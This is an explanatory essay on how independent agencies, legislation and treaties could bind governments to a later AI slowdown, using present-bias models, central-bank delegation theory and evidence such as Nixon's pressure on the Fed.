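# Independent agencies, legislation and treaties as commitment devices for AI slowdowns

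## Why a government would bind itself to slow AI later

An AI slowdown is any government measure that delays the development of more capable AI, from a speed limit to a full pause. Several proposals from 2026 concern a later slowdown, if AI becomes dangerous enough to need one. A government may adopt such a plan sincerely and still prefer to continue AI development when the time comes, because the drawbacks of slowing down are immediate while the benefits take longer. A commitment device is an arrangement made in advance so that abandoning the plan would be damaging, slow or impossible. The government might create an independent agency with power over the decision, pass a law that takes effect automatically and is hard to repeal, or join a treaty.

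### The request for an option to slow down

The best-known request came from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies, who published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatories at launch and later 1,386. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that society may need "the option to buy time". The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

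The signatories did not ask for a slowdown now, as *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) noted at the time. It also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had officially endorsed the letter. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described a request for tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories left open when that would be. A week later, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a working definition of pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability.

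In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors faster and faster. These limits are still proposals, and Amodei still calls an outright pause infeasible and undesirable.

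As of early December 2026, no government appears to have enacted a binding slowdown of its own AI developers. The frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House on safety controls and outside auditing. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026), but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026). It mentions future laws only vaguely. Legislators in the US and the UK have introduced bills to ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The British government has said that a ban is not the right approach (Stan, *70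 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). In Washington, AI legislation would have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation (Londono, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026).

In July, the employees named competition as the obstacle. Each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position in the same terms. A law that covers every company, or a treaty that covers every leading country, would relieve that pressure. But even a government that has the tools to slow AI and faces no rival must choose to use them when a slowdown is needed, and there are reasons to expect that it will not.

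### Present bias

Many people offered $500 today or $505 tomorrow take the $500. When the choice is between $500 in 365 days and $505 in 366, people tend to wait for the larger sum. The two choices differ only in how far off they are. Present bias means giving extra weight to immediate costs and benefits over all later ones. People with this bias will make a plan for next year and then want to break it when next year comes. Economists call this change in preference time inconsistency.

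Governments have reasons to behave like this that don't depend on the psychology of the people in them. *Ulysses goes to Washington* (Reeves, 2015), a Brookings Institution paper on commitment devices in public policy, quotes the economist Alan Blinder's observation that political horizons often reach no further than the next election. An official has a strong incentive to put off a policy if its burdens fall this year and its benefits arrive under a successor. Reeves also borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, in which Congress keeps telling itself that balancing the budget is a good idea for the future, but when the future arrives "in the form of a new present", Congress applies the same reasoning and puts it off again.

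The usual way to write this down needs one number, β (beta), between 0 and 1. The decision-maker counts whatever happens now at full value and multiplies everything later by β:

value today = (what happens now) + β × (everything that happens later)

At β = 1 there is no bias. Fuller versions of the model also discount each further year by a constant factor. The example below leaves this out because constant discounting never makes anyone reverse a plan.

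The numbers are an illustration and estimate nothing about AI. Suppose that a pause costs 10 when it happens, in lost revenue and growth, and that it avoids later harm worth 14. The government has β = 0.6. When it plans the pause, a year or more ahead, the cost and the benefit both lie in the future and it marks both down:

0.6 × (14 − 10) = 2.4

The pause looks worth having, and the government announces it. On the day itself the cost is immediate, and the government marks down only the avoided harm:

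0.6 × 14 − 10 = −1.6

It drops the pause. Nobody was insincere at the planning stage, and no new fact has come to light.

If a pause has cost C and avoids harm H, this government plans it whenever H is greater than C, but carries it out only if H is greater than C/β. Here C is 10 and C/β is about 16.7, so the government will plan and then abandon any pause that avoids harm worth between 10 and 16.7. Commitment devices matter for pauses in this range, where the benefit exceeds the cost but not overwhelmingly. If the harm were worth 30, and everyone could see it, the government would carry out the pause without a device.

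Spreading the cost out would help only if the government decides once. If 5 of the 10 fell on the first day and the rest later, the pause would be worth 0.6 × 14 − 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 0.4 on that day, and the government would go ahead. But if it can reopen the question every month, each month's share of the cost is immediate when it comes due. A month that costs 1 and avoids harm worth 1.4 has a value of 0.6 × 1.4 − 1 = −0.16, so the government wants to skip it. Each month is another of Elster's new presents, and a slowdown that runs for years would include many.

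A government that foresees all this knows that it won't carry out the pause it announces. It has a reason to bind itself, because, judged at the planning date, it would gain up to 2.4 from an arrangement that made the pause happen. A government that assumes it will follow through sees nothing to gain from binding itself, and that may be a bigger obstacle to commitment devices than any difficulty in designing them.

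### Three ways to hold the plan

When the pause is due, dropping it leaves the government better off by 1.6. If dropping it also brings a penalty of more than 1.6, the government keeps the pause. Reeves treats the certainty of a penalty as the defining feature of every commitment device, because it makes the commitment effective.

If the penalty arrives later, as slow damage to a reputation for instance, the government discounts it like everything else that comes later, so the penalty must exceed 1.6/0.6, or about 2.7, to be enough. Penalties on governments tend to be of this weaker, delayed kind. Reeves argues that a body that makes and unmakes laws cannot make it legally impossible for itself to break a commitment, so its commitments are always "reputational" ones that it can break, though often with considerable political damage.

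**A delay before repeal takes effect** can work with no penalty. Suppose the government can cancel the pause only by voting at least a year before it begins. By the time the losses from the pause are immediate, it is too late to cancel. At the last moment when a vote could still help, cancelling would avoid losses valued at 0.6 × 10 = 6 and give up benefits valued at 0.6 × 14 = 8.4. The government would be 2.4 worse off, so it keeps the pause. The rule moves the decision back to a date when the government still agrees with its own plan. Once the pause is running, the same delay applies to each later stretch, which deals with the problem of the monthly decision.

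The delay must be long enough that the gains from repeal arrive after the period the government treats as "now". If Blinder is right about elections, a delay that runs past the next election would do a good deal more than thirty days' notice, which would do very little. The waiting rule must also be protected from quick repeal, since a legislature that can abolish it overnight is not bound by it. Budget law gives some reason for worry. Reeves notes that the majority that can create a balanced-budget rule or a debt ceiling can usually suspend it as well, and that most nations suspended theirs in the crises of the years before 2015.

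**Giving the decision to someone else.** A decision-maker with a β above 10/14, or about 0.71, will carry out the pause unaided. For a body with β = 0.8, the pause is worth 0.8 × 14 − 10 = 1.2 on the day. A body as impatient as the government would also go ahead if it valued avoiding the long-run harm at more than 16.7. A body given a decision because it puts more weight on the long-run harm than the government does is called a conservative authority, a term unrelated to party politics. Independent central banks are the usual model.

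Delegation is not enough by itself, however. Reeves points out that Congress can overrule the Federal Reserve or take back its powers. The government in the example is still better off by 1.6 without the pause, whoever formally decides, so it will overrule its agency unless it would lose more than 1.6 by doing so. Every device on the list ultimately depends on its override cost, which is what the government would lose in votes, money, time or reputation by setting the device aside.

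| Device | How it mainly holds the plan | How the government gets out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent agency | A more patient body makes the decision | Overrules the agency, replaces its leaders or repeals its powers |
| Statute | The pause starts without a new decision, and repeal takes time and votes | Passes another law |
| Treaty | Exit requires a notice period, and other members can retaliate | Gives notice and waits, or breaks its word |

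Real arrangements combine independent agencies, legislation and treaties. A statute usually creates the agency, and a treaty often needs a statute to have any effect at home. A designer can therefore use them together to make a slowdown commitment harder to override, but should check whether one vote would remove every obstacle.

### When a device has bound a government

Many rules look strong because nobody has yet wanted to break them. A commitment device has bound a government when the government wanted to escape it and policy still followed it. In the example, this means the government sees the −1.6 when the time comes to pause, and pauses anyway.

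A commitment device binds a government only if policy follows the device when the government would prefer to do something else. A treaty that every member was content to keep does not meet this standard, however long it lasted. When a central bank raises interest rates with the finance minister's approval, observers cannot tell whether it would have done so without that approval. A government that keeps an institution but ignores its decisions has not been bound either.

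The hardest part to document is that the government wanted to be free of its commitment. Good evidence would be a failed repeal bill, a public campaign against the head of an agency, or a refused request for an exemption. A government that never tried to override a device because doing so looked too difficult or damaging leaves much less evidence, so a standard that requires such evidence probably misses some of the devices that worked best. For someone about to rely on a device, missing some that worked is safer than counting some that didn't.

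A commitment device can also bind a government temporarily. If ending a pause takes two years, the government is bound for those two years. The AI company employees asked for time, so this delay could be most of the device's value.

### Other reasons to drop a pause

A government may abandon a planned pause because it is impatient, because it has learned that the danger is smaller than it thought, or because it fears that a rival will not pause. All three can give the pause the same value on the day. A government with no present bias (β = 1) that discovers the pause would avoid harm worth only 8.4 values it at 8.4 − 10 = −1.6. If the harm is still worth 14 but a rival's refusal to pause means that 5.6 of it will happen regardless, the value is again −1.6. A penalty of 2 would hold all three governments to the pause, including the two that have good reason to drop it.

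Fear of a rival is already the main argument against slowing down. A speaker from the US Treasury said that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Amodei similarly objects to a pause on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Others think the danger is overstated. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the country's real advantage is a lead of several years in computing power, and that it can spare some of its few months' lead in research. Lifland and colleagues add that a US slowdown would slow China as well, since the American models that Chinese companies could learn from or steal would be less capable. A patient government could sincerely accept either side, but an impatient one could use the Treasury's argument as an excuse not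 to slow down.

Anthropic's conduct shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell present bias from patience. The company has promised not to use any model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable until 14 days after training it. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*, citing Reuters). A present-biased company would choose a short wait now and a longer one later, but so would a patient company that was willing to wait longer once its competitors had to wait too. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer hopelessly inadequate. That judgement depends on the size of the danger, whichever explanation is right.

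A commitment device can therefore be too strong. Reeves warns of over-commitment, in which a government ties policy too tightly to one approach and loses the flexibility to change it. In the example, if the government faces an immediate penalty of P for abandoning the pause, it keeps the pause whenever 0.6 × H − 10 is greater than −P. A penalty of 4 makes it keep only the pauses that avoid harm worth more than 10, as it wanted at the planning date. In general the right penalty is (1 − β) × C, which offsets the extra weight that impatience gives to the immediate cost. A penalty of 2 is too weak, because the government would still abandon a pause that avoids harm worth 12. A penalty above 10 is too strong, because the government would keep even a pause that avoids no harm.

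No designer will know β or C precisely, so any designer will err in one direction or the other. A delay before repeal is less sensitive to those numbers, because the government decides whether to end the pause well before the repeal takes effect, and can still cancel a pause that has stopped being worthwhile. But if a rival breaks out or the danger turns out to be imaginary during the waiting period, the pause continues until the period ends.

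## Handing the decision to a more cautious authority

Most of the theory about delegating decisions to a more cautious body comes from monetary economics. Governments that promise low inflation are often tempted to allow more, and economists have argued since the 1970s about whether an independent central bank solves this problem or only seems to. Their models need some changes before they apply to AI.

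### Why discretion produces too much inflation

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate the problem with a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody build houses there. If people build them anyway, the government's best course is to pay for dams and levees. Builders know this, so they build, and the government pays. Each decision is the best one available at the time, but the outcome is worse than if a law had banned the houses. Economists call it discretion when a government makes policy by doing whatever is best given its current situation.

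In Kydland and Prescott's model of inflation, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. Once firms and workers have set prices and wages, a government that dislikes unemployment gains from a little extra inflation. But firms and workers expect this and set prices and wages higher to begin with. Inflation ends up high enough that the government no longer thinks a further surprise is worth the extra inflation, and unemployment is no lower than it would have been with stable prices.

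Robert Barro and David Gordon developed this in 1983 into the model that most later work uses. Haubrich and Ritter (1995), in *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, write a version of it in which the policymaker tries to minimise this loss:

loss = (π − πᵉ − K + u)² + aπ²

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected. K is how far the natural level of output falls short of what society would like, u is a random shock to output, and a is the weight on inflation. A policymaker who takes expectations as given will choose, once those expectations prove correct on average:

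π = K/a − u/(1 + a)

The first term, K/a, is the inflation bias, which is present every year and does not raise average output. The second term is useful because it offsets part of each shock.

None of this requires present bias. Kydland and Prescott state that the bad outcome is "not due to myopia". Their policymaker takes the whole future into account, but goes wrong because nothing makes it consider how expectations of its policy have already affected other people's decisions. By contrast, in the AI problem in the previous section, a government with β below 1 drops its planned pause even if nobody was trying to predict what it would do.

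Companies that expect a government to back down from a slowdown will build data centres and borrow money against them, which makes the slowdown more expensive when the time comes. A commitment that companies believe early on would discourage some of that building.

### Cautious bankers, overrides and contracts

The inflation bias is K/a, so it is smaller under a central banker who puts a larger weight, a, on inflation. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) showed that society can gain by appointing someone who puts more weight on inflation than society itself does. This central banker is the original conservative authority. But a larger a also shrinks the response to shocks, u/(1 + a), so employment varies more when shocks are large. Rogoff found that the ideal weight is large but finite.

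Suppose K = 1, society's own weight is 2, and the shocks have a variance of 1, which is close to Haubrich and Ritter's example. A policymaker with society's weight produces average inflation of 0.5 and offsets a third of each shock. A banker with a weight of 5 cuts inflation to 0.2 but offsets only a sixth. The best weight in this example is a little above 5. Beyond that, the loss from unsteady output grows faster than the gain from lower inflation.

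A banker who offsets only a sixth of every shock does little damage in an ordinary year and a lot in a deep recession. In 1992, Susanne Lohmann proposed letting the government overrule or dismiss the banker, but with a penalty for doing so. The penalty deters the government except in extreme years, when the banker gives it enough of what it wants to avoid being overruled. The power therefore changes policy in the years when Rogoff's banker would do the most harm, even though the government may never use it.

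Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, found a way to avoid the trade-off in theory. The government appoints a banker who shares society's priorities and penalizes that banker in proportion to inflation. In the notation above, a penalty of 2K for each point of inflation brings average inflation to zero without changing the response to shocks.

| Who sets policy | Average inflation | Share of each shock offset | Society's expected loss |
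| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policymaker with society's weight of 2 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 2.17 |
| Banker with a weight of 5 | 0.2 | 1/6 | 1.83 |
| Fixed rule of zero inflation | 0 | none | 2.00 |
| Banker with a weight of 2 and a penalty for inflation | 0 | 1/3 | 1.67 |

The closest real example at the time was New Zealand. As Walsh describes in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* (1995), a law in force from February 1990 required the governor of the central bank and the finance minister to agree in writing on an inflation target and publish it. The target was then 0 to 2%, with listed exceptions such as natural disasters and changes in indirect taxes. A governor who missed it could lose the job. Lars Svensson's *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* reaches a similar result without a penalty by giving the bank a target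 below the rate society wants. In Walsh's model, the simple penalty works only if the banker otherwise weighs inflation against output as society does. A banker who cares only about inflation needs a more complicated contract.

### A model of the pace of AI

To apply these ideas here, let x be the pace at which developers make AI more capable. A pace of x brings a benefit of bx now and causes harm of cx²/2 later, so each equal increase in pace adds more harm than the one before. The numbers below are invented, as before.

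A government planning in advance wants the pace x that maximises bx − cx²/2, which is b/c. When the time comes to act, it multiplies only the harm, cx²/2, by β, so it maximises bx − βcx²/2 by choosing b/(βc). With b = 6, c = 2 and β = 0.6, it plans a pace of 3 but then chooses 5.

Suppose the government hands the decision to an authority that is just as impatient but multiplies the harm by a weight w. The authority picks a pace of b/(βwc). If w is 1/β, or about 1.67, the two distortions cancel and it picks the planned pace of 3. If w is 2.5, it picks 2, which is too slow but still better than the 5 the government would pick itself. By the government's own standard at the planning date, a pace of 3 is worth 9, a pace of 2 is worth 8, and a pace of 5 is worth 5. The authority would do worse than the government only if its weight were above 5, which would put the pace below 1.

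This is a better result than Rogoff's, because the bias has a different form. In the inflation model, the temptation, K, is a constant added to the policymaker's aims. Raising the weight on inflation shrinks the effect of K but distorts the response to everything else. In the pace model, the bias is a wrong weight, so correcting the weight removes it completely. If AI turns out to be more dangerous and c rises to 3, the authority with w = 1/β slows to a pace of 2, as the advance plan would have required. A Walsh-style penalty of (1 − β) × b, or 2.4, per unit of pace can also produce the planned pace. But someone has to revise that penalty whenever b changes, while the weight of 1/β needs no revision, so the cautious authority is the better tool for AI even though the penalty is better for inflation.

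All this assumes that the designer knows β. Suppose the designer believes β is 0.6 and sets the weight at 1.67, aiming for the planned pace of 3. If the authority's β is really 0.8, the authority picks a pace of 2.25; if it is 0.4, the authority picks 4.5. In the first case delegation achieves nothing, since a government with β = 0.8 would have chosen 3.75 by itself and missed the planned pace by the same distance. A designer who doesn't know β should probably aim for a moderate weight.

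It also matters why the authority is cautious. Walsh points out that a conservative central banker who could choose her own mandate would want a successor even more conservative than herself, and so on until unemployment had no weight. The same thing happens in the pace model. The authority with a weight of 1.67 picks 3 on the day only because its impatience offsets its extra worry. When it writes a rule for next year, the immediate benefit no longer tempts it but the extra worry remains, so it picks 1.8. A patient authority, with β = 1 and an ordinary view of the harm, picks 3 both times. It would be safer to look for patience, perhaps through long terms of office, than for unusual alarm. If the members are unusually alarmed, the legislature should write their mandate.

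### What the government gains by overruling the authority

An authority that holds the pace at 3 leaves the government wanting 5. On the day, by the government's own reckoning, a pace of 5 is worth 15 and a pace of 3 is worth 12.6, so it would gain 2.4 by taking the decision back. In general, the gain from overruling an authority that follows the plan is:

b²(1 − β)² / (2βc)

The authority survives if its override cost is higher than this gain. But the gain rises with the square of b. If the immediate benefits of AI grow by half, so that b is 9, the gain rises to 5.4. A designer who doubled the override cost to 4.8 as a safety margin would have protected the authority only until b reached about 8.5. So a fixed override cost that looks high when the legislature creates the agency may be too low a few years later, and AI's benefits are likely to be growing fastest just when people want a slowdown.

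Growing danger is not enough to cancel this out. If b and c both double, the planned pace is still 3, but the gain from overruling the authority doubles to 4.8. The override cost therefore has to keep up with the stakes. A long delay before an override takes effect adjusts for this automatically, because a government deciding a year ahead still prefers the planned pace, b/c.

Lohmann's argument suggests that an authority can survive even when the government would gain more than the override cost by rejecting the planned pace. Suppose that cost is 2.4 and b has risen to 9, so the plan calls for a pace of 4.5 and the government wants 7.5. If the authority insists on 4.5, the government overrules it and gets 7.5. If the authority allows 5.5, the government would gain only 2.4 by overruling it, which is no more than the cost. Measured against the plan, a pace of 7.5 causes a loss of 9 and a pace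 of 5.5 a loss of 1, so the compromise preserves most of the benefit of having an authority. However, the authority must be able to judge how much it has to concede, and critics will say that it has caved in. An authority that is stricter than the plan is at greater risk of being overruled. With b back at 6, the government gains 5.4 by overruling an authority with a weight of 2.5, more than twice what it gains by overruling one that keeps to the planned pace of 3.

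### Whether delegation only moves the problem

Bennett McCallum's *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) disputes the whole approach. McCallum argues that a government tempted to break its promise about inflation will also be tempted to break its contract with the central bank, so contracts "merely relocate" the problem. He also argues that a central bank doesn't need a contract, because it can respond to shocks and still refuse to produce needless inflation on average. This second argument seems less helpful for AI. A central bank loses nothing over the years by resisting the temptation to inflate, since people would have learned to expect the extra inflation, but a government that resists a faster pace of AI gives up a real benefit.

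Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, put the point about relocation into a formal model. The government announces a penalty for the central banker, firms and workers set wages, and then the government can change the penalty before the banker acts. Changing it brings a "reappointment cost", which rises with the square of the change. Rotondi (2000), in a reply also called *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, restates the main result as:

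inflation with delegation = inflation without delegation / (1 + φΛ²)

φ is the weight the government puts on the reappointment cost. Λ is a number above 1 that is larger when surprise inflation raises output more and when the government cares more about output. Inflation falls as φ rises, but it reaches zero only if φ is infinite. Take φ = 1, Λ = 2 and inflation of 1 without delegation. The right penalty would be 1. The government announces 1.2, then enforces only 0.8, and inflation is 0.2.

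Delegation still removes most of the inflation in this example. More surprisingly, Jensen finds that it can weaken a government's incentive to keep its word to protect its reputation. Without a central banker, the government in the example can sustain zero inflation if it values next year at least half as much as this year. With one, it must value next year at least 0.83 times as much. Reappointment costs make the outcome after a broken promise less bad, which weakens the punishment for breaking it. Jensen concludes that delegation at best leaves the credibility of the ideal policy unchanged, and does so only if reappointment is free.

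The cost has to be infinite when it rises with the square of the change, because a very small change then costs the government almost nothing, and so it always makes one. Under a fixed cost like Lohmann's, the government leaves the authority alone until the gain from an override exceeds the cost. Both kinds of cost seem realistic. Abolishing an agency has a large fixed cost, but a government can also cut the agency's budget a little or grant one more exemption, and Jensen's model describes that kind of erosion well. In the pace example, suppose that moving the authority's pace of 3 up to x costs the government 0.6 × (x − 3)². The government will move it to 4, halfway to what it wants. A good design would attach a significant cost to even small interference, for instance by requiring the government to publish any instruction it gives, as Walsh recommends for central banks.

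Bilbiie (2006), in *Deus ex machina*, goes further than McCallum and Jensen and argues that a government without some other means of commitment would never choose the right contract. It would choose one that leads to the inflation it was going to produce anyway. Making the contract harder to change only postpones the problem, unless the government is infinitely averse to changing it. This argument seems to depend on the government choosing the contract, or being free to rewrite it, when it is already tempted. In the pace model, a government that sets up its authority on the day will pick one that allows a pace of 5, while a government that does so a year earlier wants a pace of 3. Bilbiie's argument is therefore a reason to create an AI authority before a slowdown is due.

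Several economists have defended delegation by examining what makes it hard to take power back. In *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, Giordani and Spagnolo argue that political institutions create inertia, which can make renegotiating the contract difficult or impossible. Walsh argues that changing an institution is harder than changing a policy, particularly if it takes a supermajority. Rotondi adds the central banker's own reputation to Jensen's model and finds that high reappointment costs can be enough for delegation to work, even if they are not prohibitive. In the later *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, Driffill and Rotondi find that more kinds of economy can sustain zero inflation with delegation than without it.

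Visibility may matter as much as the cost itself. Al-Nowaihi and Levine, in *Independent but Accountable*, accept that a government and its central bank will sometimes both want to renegotiate, but argue that the government's reputation suffers because the public can see them do it. Jensen replies, according to Rotondi, that the benefit then comes from the assumed openness and not from delegation. That is a fair point about the theory, though the law creating an agency can require openness. Secret deals are harder to rule out. Rotondi cites Maurice Obstfeld and Kenneth Rogoff's warning that a government could quietly compensate the banker for the penalty.

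One reply to McCallum works much better for monetary policy than for AI. Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini, whom Rotondi quotes, observe that changing the central bank needs to be hard only for as long as existing wage contracts last. After that, workers and firms can adjust, so the change no longer takes them by surprise. The temptation to speed up AI doesn't end after a fixed period, so an authority overseeing a slowdown has to stay hard to change for as long as the slowdown lasts.

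Haubrich and Ritter's work on timing suggests that governments will be slow to delegate. In their example, a permanent rule is always better than permanent discretion, yet a government that can still commit later prefers to wait in about 30% of years. Making shocks 10% more variable raises that to about 35%. For the same reason, a government is reluctant to abandon a rule it already has, and greater uncertainty makes it more inclined to keep whichever arrangement is in place. If this carries over to AI, uncertainty about the danger will delay the creation of an authority but help protect an existing one.

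## How independent central banks have held up under political pressure

Theory doesn't settle whether a government that delegates a decision will respect the result, but central banks provide decades of evidence. Many governments have wanted lower interest rates than their central bank would set. Lower rates encourage borrowing and spending, which can raise output for a while but also pushes up prices.

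Most studies compare inflation between countries whose laws give the central bank more or less independence. These comparisons can't show by themselves that a bank has constrained its government, since inflation may be low because nobody powerful wants it higher. Cases in which a government openly opposed its central bank are better evidence of this, but there are far fewer of them and they support different conclusions.

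### Legal independence and inflation

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scored the central bank laws of 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. It rated each law from 0 to 1 on 16 criteria, covering how the governor is appointed and dismissed, who has the final say over policy, how much priority the bank must give to stable prices, and how freely it may lend to the government. Industrial countries with higher scores had lower inflation. Among developing countries, the scores had no clear relationship with inflation.

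A year later, *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) reported the best-known result in this literature. Alesina and Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988, measuring independence as the average of two earlier indexes. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent banks and average inflation of about 3%. New Zealand and Spain had the least independent banks and average inflation of about 8%. Independence had no visible relationship with unemployment, growth or the year-to-year variation in growth. Rogoff's model predicts that a conservative authority will lower inflation but make output less steady, and the second effect seemed to be absent. But 16 countries are a small sample, and Alesina and Summers mostly compared averages without adjusting for other differences between the countries.

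Later researchers collected much more data. In *Central Bank Independence in the World*, Garriga (2016) coded the laws of 182 countries from 1970 to 2012. In *More Effective Than We Thought*, Garriga and Rodriguez (2020) studied 118 developing countries and found that greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation, with a stronger relationship in more democratic countries. The 1992 result may differ because many developing countries reformed their central banks in the 1990s, so the earlier study had few real reforms to examine.

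Romelli (2024), in *Trends in Central Bank Independence*, counted 370 reforms of central bank law in 155 countries between 1923 and 2023, and found that governments were still strengthening independence after the pandemic. Romelli's earlier work found that elections, previous reforms, pressure from neighbouring countries and bouts of inflation all help lead governments to reform. The effect of a reform that follows unusually high inflation is hard to measure, because inflation will often fall afterwards whatever the reform does.

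Central bankers tend to describe the evidence more confidently. In *Resisting the Siren Song of Easy Money* (2026), Kovner, who directs research at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, calls independence a commitment device and concludes that it delivers lower and less volatile inflation on average, even among rich countries alone. The correlation is well established, but three lines of research complicate the claim that independence is the cause.

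### Whether independence causes low inflation

Adam Posen argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) that low inflation and independent central banks both result from political pressure by the financial sector. Lenders have reason to oppose inflation because it erodes the value of their loans. Where the financial sector opposes inflation and has political influence, it secures both low inflation and legal protection for the central bank. Posen built an index of this opposition from features such as whether banks may also deal in securities and whether the country has a federal system. When he controlled for this index, legal independence no longer predicted inflation.

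If Posen is right, a law making the central bank independent won't lower inflation in a country that lacks a constituency for low inflation. But the index measures that constituency only indirectly, and federalism could affect inflation in other ways. Lenders may also keep inflation low by defending the central bank when politicians attack it. In that case the law and the constituency both matter, and Posen's comparison understates the law's effect.

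In a 1998 paper, *Central Bank Independence and Disinflationary Credibility*, Posen found that countries with more independent central banks did not lose less output when they brought inflation down. If firms and workers had believed the banks' promises, they should have adjusted wages and prices sooner, which would have reduced the loss. This is a reason to doubt that AI companies would cut back on data centres just because a legislature had created an authority to slow them down, since they might wait until they had seen it refuse a government's demands.

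Law and practice can also differ. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti counted how often each country changed its central bank governor. The rate ranged from about once every 33 years in Iceland to almost once a year in Argentina. In developing countries, this turnover predicted inflation, but legal independence did not. The causal claim therefore rests on whether governments obey the law rather than on what it provides.

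Governor turnover is also an imperfect measure of independence. High inflation can lead to a governor's dismissal, as Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2008) found in a study of 137 countries, *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?* So part of the correlation between turnover and inflation comes from inflation causing dismissals. A long term of office doesn't necessarily show independence either, because a governor who always does what the government wants has little reason to fear dismissal.

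The third complication is that reform works better in some countries than in others. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) divided countries by how strongly their political systems constrain politicians. It predicted that reform would achieve little at either end of the scale, because strongly constrained politicians were not misusing monetary policy much in the first place and weakly constrained ones can ignore the new law. As predicted, reforms reduced inflation in countries with middling constraints and had little or no effect elsewhere.

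This supports a causal effect in some countries, but suggests that an average across all of them means little. Where reform brought inflation down, government spending tended to rise, which Acemoglu and colleagues call the seesaw effect. Politicians who can no longer please supporters with loose monetary policy may do so through the budget. Similarly, a government might respect a limit on the pace of private AI development but expand a military programme outside the authority's remit, or subsidise chips and data centres so that progress jumps when the limit ends. A law that covers only one route to faster AI may therefore achieve less than the authority's own figures suggest.

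### Nixon and Burns

President Richard Nixon believed that tight monetary policy had contributed to his defeat in the 1960 election. In January 1970 he made Arthur Burns, a friend and former White House adviser, chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. As the 1972 election approached, he pressed Burns to loosen policy. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, sets out the evidence that Burns gave way.

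Some of the evidence that Nixon pressured Arthur Burns, the Federal Reserve chairman, comes from Nixon's secret recordings. In February 1972 Nixon told an adviser that "war is going to be declared if he [Burns] doesn't come around some". Burns's private diary records a stern letter from Nixon urging him to expand the money supply, and Burns's later assurances that Nixon need not worry about it. In the last quarter of 1971, monetary policy was more than 1.5 percentage points looser than economic conditions can explain.

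Votes on the Fed's rate-setting committee are consistent with this account. Between Burns's appointment and the 1972 election, members cast 22 dissenting votes, and 20 of them favoured tighter policy than the committee adopted. From the election until Nixon resigned, 12 of 17 dissents favoured easier policy.

None of this evidence is an admission by Burns that he yielded to political pressure. The economist Robert Hetzel has argued that Burns sincerely thought inflation had causes other than monetary policy, such as the power of unions. But Burns's colleagues kept objecting that policy was too loose until the election, which is hard to explain by his view of inflation alone.

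To estimate how political pressure on the Fed affected prices, Drechsel went through presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 contacts with Fed officials, including 160 under Nixon and 6 under Bill Clinton. A president may contact the Fed just for advice in a recession, so to isolate pressure, Drechsel used a statistical model in which each economic variable depends on the past values of all of them. Drechsel looked for unexpected changes in which contacts rose, interest rates fell and prices rose together, using late 1971 as a known example.

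Ten extra contacts between a president and the Fed in one quarter lowered interest rates by a percentage point at first and left prices about 4% higher after several years. Nixon and Burns had 34 contacts in the second half of 1971. Half that many works out to prices about 7% higher after a decade. An earlier version of the paper, Drechsel's *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, put the increase above 8%. The latest estimates show no gain in output or employment, so a president who pressures the Fed to boost growth seems to get only inflation.

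The direction of the effect on prices is partly an assumption, because the model counts only surprises in which prices rise at first. The data show how large the effect is and how long it lasts. The result also depends heavily on one episode, which happened while the US was abandoning the dollar's link to gold. To check for this, Drechsel estimated a general inflationary shock in 1971 without using the contacts, and found that it raised prices only briefly. Adding pressure from Lyndon Johnson in the 1960s gave results similar to the main estimate.

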